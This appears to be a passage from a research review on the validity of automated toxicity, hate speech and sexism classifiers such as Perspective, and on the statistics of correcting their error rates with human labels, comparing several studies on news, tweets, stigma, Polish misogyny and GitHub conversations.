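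| Hate speech | Attacks on people for a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnicity | "People of that faith should not be allowed to live here." |
| Sexism | Claims that justify unequal roles for men and women | "Women are happiest when a man makes the decisions." |
| Misogyny | Hostility that enforces those roles | "She ran for office, so she deserves the threats." |

A single sentence can belong to several of these constructs. But only the toxicity example contains an insult, so a classifier that had mostly learned to recognise insults could detect that example and miss the other four.

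Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers use the scores in three ways. Some use the toxicity score as intended, to study toxic language. Others use the identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and usually admit that the two are not the same. The rest use the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, without mentioning that it was defined to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues rightly consider this last use the most serious problem, but they don't say how many papers it affects.

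A study might use toxicity scores to test whether politicians have become less civil. If politicians stop calling each other idiots and start calling each other traitors, their scores could fall while their incivility gets worse. The study would then report an improvement, and adding more tweets would only make this wrong answer look more precise. Real data give this concern some support, since Perspective matched human judgements of incivility poorly on tweets by members of Congress.

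Misogyny classifiers have a similar problem, and researchers agree less about the construct. In *Divided by discipline?*, Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024) reviewed 45 studies from 2012 to 2022 that tried to detect sexism or misogyny online. They build on the philosopher Kate Manne's distinction between sexism, which justifies patriarchal norms, and misogyny, which polices them. Much of the computational work uses the two words interchangeably. Its definitions of misogyny range from abuse directed at women or a closely related group to a hate crime that arises from a cultural hatred of women.

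The studies are more alike in their data and methods. Of the 45, 36 used English text, 28 used Twitter and 32 sorted texts into two classes, such as misogynistic or not. Twenty-four relied on labels from an existing dataset, so a definition that one team chose for its own purposes can pass into many later classifiers. Dutta and colleagues report that when Samory and others relabelled existing datasets using their own codebook, they kept only about 60% of the "sexist" labels. A classifier trained on the original labels could reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong, by the new codebook, about many of the texts it flagged.

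Yes-or-no labels also tend to capture open hostility better than subtler sexism. The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguish hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, which presents women as delicate and in need of men's protection. In one of the reviewed studies, Jha and Mamidi found that benevolent sexism on Twitter was harder to detect than hostile sexism and that users retweeted it much more. Zeinert and others studied Danish posts and included neosexism, in which people profess equality but retain negative feelings towards women. Neosexism was the most common form of misogyny in their data and caused most of the disputes among annotators.

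In ManoWhisper's case, the paternalism that Padda describes and Butker's advice to the women graduating from college are both close to benevolent sexism, and a classifier trained on tweets labelled as misogynistic may detect neither.

Dutta and colleagues excluded most papers that only introduce a dataset, and their search ended in 2022, before researchers began using LLM judges widely. A prompt for an LLM judge could explicitly cover benevolent sexism, but researchers would still need to check whether the judge applies the definition correctly.

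### Why Perspective became the standard

Perspective became widely used for reasons that had little to do with construct validity. Hartmann and colleagues first cite its release in 2017, after a surge in online abuse and in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and accepted raw text. A social scientist with a million tweets and no budget had few alternatives. Perspective also beat academic hate speech classifiers in realistic tests, although it still performed poorly in absolute terms.

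Perspective gained credibility from the organizations associated with it. Google owned it, it grew out of a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, and the New York Times adopted a moderation tool that used it. Jigsaw's 2021 press release reported that the gaming platform FACEIT had cut toxic messages by 20% and that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, needed 60% less human moderation. These results concern moderation and don't show that a percentage computed from the scores is correct.

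One plausible explanation for Perspective's wide use is that, once enough researchers had used it, its popularity became a reason to choose it. A new study could compare its results with earlier ones, and developers built the tool into widely used tests of language models. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search. They did not ask researchers why they had chosen Perspective.

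Jigsaw deserves some credit for how much outsiders know about the tool's faults. It published papers, training data and a model card, which sets out a model's intended uses and test results. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw also released the individual judgements of almost 9,000 raters, which let researchers study disagreements that a single label would hide. Jigsaw showed in its own presentation slides how a naively trained model could give the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. It advised against fully automated moderation and using scores to judge people's character.

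Rieder and Skop found that this openness went well beyond what large platforms normally offer but was incomplete. In 2021 they could find a public model card only for the English toxicity model, and Jigsaw never made the composition of its main training data fully clear.

Hartmann and colleagues concede that the amount of criticism of Perspective does not show that it was worse than its closed competitors, because nobody has comparable evidence about those. They also accept that they may have neglected cases in which it worked well. These concessions do not make an unchecked Perspective score more reliable, but both are reasons to distrust a commercial replacement whose only advantage is having fewer published failures.

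### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues use Perspective's failures to derive ten requirements for its replacement. The first five are technical, and the other five concern who runs the tool and how.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind each result, with versions that researchers can cite |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying |
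| Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree about a text |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and published results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source software outside any company's control, and separate from the models it evaluates |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and labelling instructions that outsiders can audit |
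| Legitimacy | A definition developed with affected communities that preserves their disagreements |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and corrections |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the departure of any one funder |

The call for citable versions is a response to Jigsaw retraining its classifier without telling most users. Independence would prevent the same tool from both filtering another model's training data and grading that model.

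According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify measures toxicity as Jigsaw defined it. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models for screening text, take their definitions from a prompt. A researcher who studies incivility could therefore define it in the prompt, which would address one cause of mismatch between the score and the researcher's concept. But two studies that use different prompts are using different instruments, and each needs its own validation.

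Some requirements conflict. Scoring a comment in context requires handling data about its author and target, and publishing details about the annotators could expose people from the groups most affected by abuse. Long-term funding is another obstacle, because research grants usually end long before a classifier stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues have not tested their requirements on a working system or estimated what one would cost.

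The validity requirement is the most useful for someone who wants to score podcasts. If Jigsaw had stated clearly that it had tested Perspective only on short written comments, a researcher would have known that it hadn't been tested on transcripts. But a developer can't test every kind of material in advance, so the researcher would still have to label a sample of transcripts even if a tool met all ten requirements.

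Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, for use until a successor exists. Researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective on these texts, but not on texts outside the archive. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights reported alongside them.

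## The arithmetic: how classifier errors become rates and rankings

Any successor to Perspective will make errors too, and a published rate adds them to the real toxicity. The classifier flags some of the toxic sentences, in proportion to its recall, and some of the harmless ones, in proportion to its false positive rate:

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

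In an invented example, a podcast has 10,000 sentences, 1% of them toxic, and a classifier has 70% recall and a 3% false positive rate. The classifier flags 70 of the 100 toxic sentences and 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones. In total it flags 367 sentences, or 3.67% of the podcast, with a precision of about 19%.

Now suppose the true share doubles to 2%. The classifier flags 140 toxic sentences and 294 harmless ones, so the flagged share rises only to 4.34%, an increase of less than a fifth.

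### Comparing shows with different error rates

Classifier errors can hide a difference between two shows but can't create one, as long as the error rates are the same for both. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about drug discovery, sets out the algebra. The false positives cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to recall minus the false positive rate. Here that factor is 0.67, so a true gap of one percentage point is measured as 0.67 points, and the shows stay in the right order.

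The order can change if the error rates differ between shows. Suppose 1% of another show's sentences are toxic, but its hosts swear more among friends, which raises the false positive rate to 6%. The classifier then flags 6.64% of its sentences, compared with 4.34% for the show with twice as much toxic speech. Even a rise in the false positive rate from 3% to 3.7% increases the flagged share about as much as doubling toxic speech from 1% to 2%.

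Knowing the average false positive rate doesn't solve this. For the two shows with 1% toxic speech, that average is 4.5%. Using it to correct both shows' measured rates, by the method explained below, gives an impossible −1.3% for the first show and 3.3% for the one with more swearing.

A classifier with high overall accuracy can still produce misleading results. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, ran Perspective on 448,000 human-labelled Civil Comments. It was 92% accurate, with an F1 of 0.79, but its errors were spread unevenly across comments. When they used its labels to study what predicts toxicity, they found that the number of likes had a small negative effect. They could detect no such effect with the human labels. They also reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. In 85% of them, the researchers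 reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one study corrected its results for classifier errors.

### Counting episodes with at least one flag

Some rankings count the episodes that contain at least one flagged segment. If an episode has n harmless segments and each has a probability f of being a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

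The term in brackets is the chance that the classifier correctly passes one segment, and raising it to the nth power gives the chance that it passes all n. With f at 1%, an entirely harmless episode has about an 18% chance of counting as toxic if it has 20 segments, 45% if it has 60, and 70% if it has 120.

Longer shows therefore look worse even if nobody on them says anything toxic. Real toxic remarks accumulate in the same way, so a perfect classifier would have the same problem. In the podcast ranking by Rizwan and colleagues, if every minute had a 0.3% chance of being flagged, 15% of Bannon's 54-minute episodes and 5% of O'Reilly's 18-minute ones would have at least one flag, close to the published 15% and 6%.

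Scoring a segment by its highest-scoring chunk increases the number of flagged segments. If each of four chunks has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the segment has a 3.9% chance. Grouping chunks into segments this way doesn't change the share of flagged episodes, because a single high-scoring chunk flags the episode either way. But an episode of 60 such segments contains 240 chunks, so it has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm.

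In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, since a host who swears once will probably swear again. This clustering lowers the share of episodes with at least one false alarm. If a tenth of the episodes had a false positive rate of 10% and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but only about 10% of 60-segment episodes would contain a false alarm. The formula therefore indicates only the direction of the problem. The share of flagged minutes is a better basis for a ranking.

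### Correcting the flagged share

If the error rates are known, the first formula can be solved for the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For the first podcast, this is (3.67 − 3) ÷ (70 − 3), or 0.67 ÷ 67, which gives the correct 1%.

The correction depends on where the error rates come from. Suppose the researcher takes the false positive rate from the classifier's original test set, where it was 1%. The correction becomes (3.67 − 1) ÷ (70 − 1), and the estimate is about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate and slightly worse than no correction. When toxic speech is rare, as it is here, an error in recall distorts the estimate less than an error in the false positive rate. If the researcher borrowed only the recall, at 90%, and used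 the right false positive rate, the estimate would be 0.8%.

If the borrowed rate is too high, the estimate can fall below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and it sets negative estimates to zero. A zero obtained this way is weak evidence that a podcast contains no toxic speech.

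The problem gets worse as the true share falls. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studies police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus, which make up about one report in a thousand. At that frequency, a false positive rate of 0.2% produces about twice as many false alarms as there are true cases. The study therefore applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports where such cases are about a thousand times as common. A podcast researcher could similarly apply the correction only to sentences that mention women, but the result would describe only those sentences.

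Using one set of error rates for everything being compared is also risky. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using an LLM judge to mark exam answers as correct or incorrect. The arithmetic is the same, with "correct" in place of "toxic". On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points.

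The correction made the ranking more wrong because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Recall minus the false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting range was from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when the rates differ. The same advice applies to a ranking of podcasts.

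### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Newer methods start from a validation sample drawn from the material itself. The simplest is prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). To estimate a rate, the researcher measures how far the share of the sample that the classifier flags exceeds the share that people label toxic, then subtracts that excess from the flagged share of the full collection. If the classifier flags 37 of 1,000 sampled sentences and people label 10 toxic, the excess is 2.7 points. Subtracting it from the full collection's flagged share of 3.67% leaves about 1%. The method requires no assumptions about how the classifier works, but the basic version needs a random sample.

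*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that depends on how useful the machine labels are. If they are poor, the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presents design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers label some kinds of text more often than others, and tests it on 18 text classification tasks. A statistical model first predicts the human label for every text. Where a human label exists, the method divides the model's error by the probability that the researchers would select that text, then adds the result to the prediction. If a sentence had a one-in-ten chance of selection, its error counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar sentences that nobody read. The researchers must know these probabilities, and none may be zero. A team that reads only flagged sentences can't use the method, because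 it has no information about the rest.

The table shows how much machine labels add to 1,000 human labels for the first podcast. It uses the standard variance formulas and assumes an almost unlimited supply of machine labels. The ranges are approximate because a random sample of 1,000 sentences would contain only about ten toxic ones.

| Use of the 1,000 human labels | 95% range around the true 1% |
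|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 points |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±0.62 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.58 points |
| Human labels alone, about 210 from flagged and 790 from unflagged sentences, reweighted | ±0.42 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which agrees with the order of the first two methods here. But in this example both are worse than reporting the human labels alone. Even PPI++ improves the estimate only as much as about 140 extra human labels would. The classifier helps most when it is used to choose the sample before labelling starts, because it shows where toxic sentences are likely to be. This improves the estimate more than doubling the number of labels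 would.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If half the texts deserve the label, it does so when the judge is right about 85% of the time, both on texts that deserve the label and on texts that don't. By the same formula, if only 1% deserve it, the judge must be right more than 99% of the time on both. They tested seven LLM judges on predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier task.

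*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform safety system that uses machine learning to choose a probability sample each day. An LLM then labels the sample, and the system reports a rate with a confidence interval. The process is cheap enough to repeat daily, but the LLM's errors remain in the rate unless someone measures them.

### How many human labels

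The number of labels needed depends on how rare the toxic speech is and what the researcher wants to know. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels give a range less than 10 percentage points wide when a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate flags 30% of texts. A range that wide would be useless for a podcast with a true share of 1%. A researcher using random samples and human labels alone would need about 2,300 labels per show to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a show with 1% toxic sentences and one with 2%, or roughly 120,000 labels for 52 podcasts.

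These figures treat sentences as independent. Sentences from one episode share a host and a topic, so 1,000 sentences from five episodes are less informative than 1,000 from 500 episodes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by recalculating its estimate 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random instead of single comments. A podcast study could draw whole episodes at random in the same way.

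Most published tests instead measure how well the corrected labels show the relationship between, say, toxicity and some feature of the text or author. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two main methods on four datasets. Both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that, both were on average closer to the right answer than expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning usually did best. On a misinformation dataset, though, it did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why.

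The human labels also contain errors. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, studied this using about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, asking how personal attacks relate to whether the editor was logged in. In 200 repetitions with different samples, neither the uncorrected scores nor a correction that treated two crowd workers' combined labels as the truth ever produced a 95% interval containing the reference value. When a more reliable panel decided the labels for a random part of the sample, the intervals contained the reference value in 94% to 98% of runs.

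Chew and Williams suggest that people label 10–20% of the collection and that an expert decide 10–25% of those cases, with disagreements chosen more often. For the Wikipedia comments, that means at least 11,600 labels and 1,160 expert decisions. If the expert's definition of a personal attack is wrong, the corrected result will be wrong too.

In the broadest test, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025, *Large Language Model Hacking*) used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Researchers using just 100 human labels and no machine labels would find an effect that wasn't there about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human labels with uncorrected machine labels.

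Statistical corrections brought these false discoveries down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This is a real drawback, though part of the increase occurs because the corrected ranges accurately reflect how little a small sample can establish. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But label accuracy explained only a small part of the risk of wrong conclusions, which were most common where the true result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

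### Reusing a validation sample

Labelling a new sample every week is expensive, so researchers may want to validate once and apply the result to later material. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) tried this with Perspective to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. For each platform, crowd workers labelled about 1,150 comments from August 2021, and Wu and Resnick used the labels to convert Perspective's scores into probabilities.

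Without this step, the estimates were far too high on all three platforms. The corrected estimates put toxic comments at about 13% on YouTube, 9% on Twitter and 8% on Reddit. The conversion also differed somewhat between platforms. A score of 0.5 meant a higher chance of toxicity on YouTube than on Twitter or Reddit.

Applying the result to a later period requires an assumption about what stays the same. One assumption is that a comment with a given score is as likely to be toxic in December as it was in August. Another is that the spread of scores within toxic comments and within harmless comments stays the same, while the mix of the two changes. The Rogan–Gladen correction is a simple version of the second. The choice of assumption mattered more than sampling error and changed the ranking. In late 2022, Twitter ranked as more toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and less toxic under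 the second.

Perspective changed in May 2022 and began scoring many comments much lower. Wu and Resnick calibrated both versions, but their toxicity estimates still fell sharply at the changeover under the second assumption and hardly moved under the first. Toxicity probably did not drop overnight on three platforms, so this result favours the first assumption.

Lee and colleagues prefer the second assumption for LLM judges because it allows the true share to change. Their simulation supports them, but it holds the judge's error rates fixed, and those may change when a classifier moves from one show to another. Wu and Resnick have real data, but only one such event. They suggest labelling a second sample from the later material to see which assumption holds. A better classifier also reduces the error that a wrong assumption causes. In their simulations, the wrong assumption gave an estimate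 of 98% with a weak classifier when the true share was 33%, and 63% with a strong one when the true share was 60%.

When estimating a single rate at a single time, Wu and Resnick advise using the classifier at most to choose what to label. A large set of machine labels becomes valuable when the same validation sample can be reused for many later weeks, provided someone checks whether it still applies.

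### When uncorrected scores are enough

Uncorrected scores work well for finding passages to read. In the first podcast, a researcher who reads the 367 flagged sentences finds 70 toxic ones, compared with about four in 367 sentences chosen at random.

Very large differences can also be trusted without a full correction. If 25% of another show's sentences were flagged, false alarms could explain the gap only if its false positive rate were above 24%. Labelling a random sample of about a hundred harmless sentences from that show would normally be enough to rule out a rate that high.

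A researcher can estimate a classifier's precision, the share of flagged sentences that are actually toxic, by checking a random sample of them. Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives a minimum for the true share of toxic sentences, because it leaves out any that the classifier missed. For the first podcast, this minimum is 3.67% × 19%, or about 0.7%, subject to sampling error.

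## Comparisons with human labels in new kinds of text

To correct the share of text that a classifier flags, researchers need its error rates on the text being measured. Finding those rates requires people to label some of that text. Several research groups have done this for text unlike the classifiers' training data. Most of the classifiers did far worse than on their own test sets, but errors stayed small in a study of software developers' discussions.

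### Incivility in news and politics

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested whether Perspective could measure civility in three television programmes. They collected transcripts of PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's The Rachel Maddow Show and Fox News's Hannity for 17 days in February 2019. One research assistant read each transcript and marked the notably uncivil turns. Other assistants rated 219 excerpts of about 200 words for rudeness, hostility, quarrelsomeness and agitation, without knowing why the excerpts had been chosen.

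| Programme | Uncivil turns per transcript, marked by people | Turns per transcript that Perspective scored 0.5 or more | Average human rating of excerpts (10 = least civil) | Average Perspective score of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannity | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 0.33 |
| The Rachel Maddow Show | 1.2 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| PBS NewsHour | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.17 |

Perspective rated Hannity the least civil, as people did, but it rated PBS less civil than Maddow, while people rated Maddow less civil than PBS. Its scores correlated at 0.51 with the human ratings of excerpts and only 0.29 with the counts for whole transcripts. The assistants had looked for uncivil excerpts, so the excerpt averages don't represent each programme's usual tone. The whole-transcript counts also disagree with Perspective on the order of PBS and Maddow, although only one person read each transcript.

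Maddow's incivility is mostly sarcasm. In one excerpt she mocks President Trump for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July and predicts that he will claim to have invented rap music. People rated it 7.6 out of 10 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.10. In the Kharagpur group's podcast ranking, 16% of Maddow's episodes counted as toxic, compared with 47% for left-leaning podcasts as a whole. Part of that gap may be due to sarcasm that Perspective missed.

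Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since 2021, but the classifier did no better in a later test on political speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 article in which Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin compared Perspective's scores with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. At a threshold low enough to flag every uncivil tweet, an F1 of 0.33 would mean that at least four in five flagged tweets were civil.

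*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) had assumed the opposite. It inferred from Jigsaw's definition that a toxicity classifier should recognise political incivility, and used Detoxify to score posts by American legislators. The researchers labelled some posts by hand and set the cutoff at 0.82, which flagged 24,242 tweets, or 0.8%. They reported that 47.1% of Democratic and 32.6% of Republican legislators had posted uncivil content on Twitter.

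Setting the cutoff from labelled posts is better than taking 0.7 from Jigsaw's documentation. But if no cutoff works for Perspective on congressional tweets, there may be none for Detoxify either, since it was trained on the same kind of labels. The party comparison also requires similar error rates for Democrats and Republicans, which a single cutoff doesn't guarantee.

### Hate speech on an ordinary day

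Classifying posts is easier in a dataset collected by searching for abuse than in ordinary posts. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, avoided this problem by drawing tweets at random from everything posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 each from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and they used the majority label. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

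The researchers measured performance by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet when the tweets are ranked from highest to lowest score. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the share of hateful tweets, here 0.7%. Across models, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

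Part of this drop occurs because hate speech is rare in the random sample, but anyone who measures it on a real platform has the same problem.

Perspective did better than most of its rivals. Tonneau and colleagues used its identity attack score, the closest match to their definition of hate speech, and it beat the best open-source classifier in every language except German. Its average precision was 37.7% against 16% in French, but only 10.1% against 9% in English. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's advantage to Jigsaw's focus on performance in real use, whereas academics usually develop classifiers on their own datasets. In Nigeria, however, a classifier built for Nigerian tweets reached 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. The Nigerian classifier's developers had used some of the same definitions and instructions as HateDay's annotators.

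Not even the best model for each language or country had precision and recall both above 50%. These estimates are rough, since the Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets and the Indian one, the largest, 430. The scores were more useful for finding hate than for counting it. Moderators would need to read at least the top-scoring 10% of tweets to catch over 80% of the hateful ones. That is a heavy workload, but reading tweets at random would take eight times as long.

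### Stigma, sexism and misogyny

Toxicity scores do even worse when the harmful text is seldom rude. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 470 excerpts from American news articles and Reddit posts that mentioned one of six conditions, including schizophrenia, autism and alcoholism. Two psychology professors and two doctoral students, all specialists in stigma, labelled the excerpts and settled disagreements by discussion. They found stigma in 87 of the excerpts. In one example, someone doesn't want a woman with a history of alcohol problems anywhere near the family.

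The toxicity scores of excerpts with and without stigma overlapped heavily. The correlation between toxicity and stigma was 0.064, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. A chart of toxicity in posts about schizophrenia would therefore show very little about stigma.

A classifier trained specifically to detect stigma also failed. Baes and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on interviews in which a chatbot had asked people about a fictional person with depression. Its F1 was 0.91 on held-out interviews and 0.27 on the news and Reddit excerpts. It labelled 76% of the excerpts as stigmatising when the true share was 19%. Training on stigma itself did not help much, because people express it differently in news reports and Reddit posts than in answers to an interviewer.

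*Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2021) had found similar problems with sexism classifiers. The researchers collected 764 statements, 536 of them sexist, from surveys that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes. The labels on these statements are unusually reliable, since the majority of five crowd workers agreed with the surveys' classification for 97% of them. The researchers also asked crowd workers to remove the sexism from tweets by changing as few words as possible. For example, "Women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men".

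A simple word-based model had an F1 of about 0.90 on tweets like those it was trained on. Its F1 fell below 0.70 when the researchers replaced the harmless tweets with reworded ones. On the survey statements, the best model was a version of BERT trained on mixed data that included both tweets and survey statements, and its F1 was only 0.63. The formal style of the surveys accounts for some of the difficulty, but even models trained only on survey statements reached at most 0.72.

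Perspective was the weakest method on tweets. It did worse than a rule that labeled a tweet sexist if it contained any gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress".

The most recent test is in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026). Gajewska collected 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. She compared several models' performance on 174 of them and on 200 comments labelled for harmful language in general from Wykop.pl, a Polish social networking site. The F1 figures are averages over harmful and harmless comments.

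| Model | F1 on general harmful language | F1 on misogyny |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-Guard, a Polish safety classifier | 0.875 | 0.632 |
| HerBERT-Guard, another Polish safety classifier | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| Polish BERT, fine-tuned on Wykop.pl comments | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| Polish BERT, fine-tuned on the misogyny comments | – | 0.753 |

HerBERT-Guard had the lowest score on general harmful language but the highest of the three transferred models on misogyny, so someone choosing a classifier by its published score would have picked one that did worse on misogyny.

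The labels weaken this comparison somewhat, because two large language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, labelled every comment and an expert decided only where they disagreed. When the expert separately labelled 100 random comments, GPT-5.5 had given the same label to 79 of them. If the final labels were also wrong about a fifth of the time, a classifier that is right on 87.5% of comments would appear to be right on about 73%. Bielik-Guard appeared to be right on 65.5%, so label errors could explain much of its drop, but probably not all.

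### Where the errors come from

The keyword searches that supply training data cause many of these failures, because a classifier can learn the topic of the search instead of the abuse. In one widely used collection of sexist tweets, many tweets were personal attacks on a woman on television named Kat. These attacks were rude but often not sexist, and Samory and colleagues found that "kat" became one of their word-based model's strongest signals that a tweet was not sexist. The model would therefore be more likely to miss a sexist tweet about her. The gendered-word rule had an F1 of 0.73 on the collection's original labels, so a method could score fairly well on this test without distinguishing sexism from other mentions of gender.

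Their crowd workers also relabelled 1,356 tweets from two collections that other researchers had labelled sexist. They judged only 461, about a third, to be sexist, far fewer than the 60% that Dutta and colleagues report in their review.

HateDay provides some evidence that the choice of targets in training data matters more than the amount of data. Political hate was common in the random tweets but rare in academic datasets, and classifiers often missed it. Classifiers performed better in languages and countries where the datasets covered the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76), but not significantly better where there were more labelled examples. These correlations are suggestive at best because they cover only 12 languages and countries.

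Swearing causes many of the false alarms. On average, nearly a third of the 50 tweets with the highest hate scores in each HateDay sample were offensive but not hateful. Every sample had between 2.5 and 19 offensive tweets for each hateful one, so a classifier that can't distinguish the two will mostly flag tweets that are merely offensive.

Hede and colleagues isolated this effect by putting 2,671 words from the news programmes into five bland sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page." Of the 65 words they considered offensive, 54% raised at least one sentence's toxicity score above 0.5. So did some inoffensive words that are common in news reports, including "killed", "rape" and "shooting", along with several names of social groups. Perspective uses some context, since nearly half the offensive words never raised a score above 0.5. But programmes that report on wars and trials will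 still get more false alarms.

Classifiers can also miss hostility that contains no swearing. Samory and colleagues found that toxicity scores could help detect aggressively worded sexism but not sexism in a neutral or friendly tone. A Polish comment in Gajewska's collection says that a peasant woman can leave the barn but the barn will never leave her. It contains no insult that would appear on a list of swear words. Hartmann and colleagues cite similar findings for Perspective, which detected antisemitism only at a very basic level and missed hate that readers need background knowledge to recognise.

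Classifiers also fail to distinguish using hateful words from quoting them. In one high-scoring tweet in HateDay, the user asks whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Kristina Gligorić and others showing that language-processing systems label counterspeech, in which people quote abuse to oppose it, as hateful. On PBS, many of the offensive words came from guests describing what had happened to them, including a woman who had suffered sexual abuse and a teacher whose school had had a shooting. A programme that interviews victims can therefore get a higher toxicity score than one that mocks politicians.

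Some of these mechanisms raise the count and others lower it, by amounts that depend on the text, so there is no general rule for adjusting a toxicity rate without labelling some of the text.

### A model that held up on GitHub

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) counted toxic conversations on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. It covered 124,757 conversations, most of them from 2024, across 340 projects. Toxicity on GitHub often consists of condescension or dismissiveness, while harsh words about code can be normal.

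To account for this, they defined a conversation as toxic if its language could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome, and they excluded professional criticism of code, however severe. Ministral, a language model small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, read each whole conversation and labelled it. It also gave each conversation a score out of ten for each of eight features, such as hostility towards a person, hostility towards code, and escalation. A random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, used these scores to predict which labels were likely to be wrong. People then reviewed those conversations.

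The random forest was trained on 898 GitHub conversations that people had labelled for an earlier study. In tests on parts of that data not used for training, it detected 69% of Ministral's mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues then tested the method on 314 conversations, 71 of them toxic, from an independent dataset that covered a different period and used a different sampling method. Ministral labelled 297 correctly. The researchers report a weighted F1 of 0.96, which is the average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless conversations, weighted by the number of each. However, with 17 errors in 314, the weighted F1 can be at most about 0.95. The same counts imply an F1 between 0.86 and 0.89 for the toxic conversations alone, which is still much better than any of the transferred classifiers did on stigma, sexism or misogyny.

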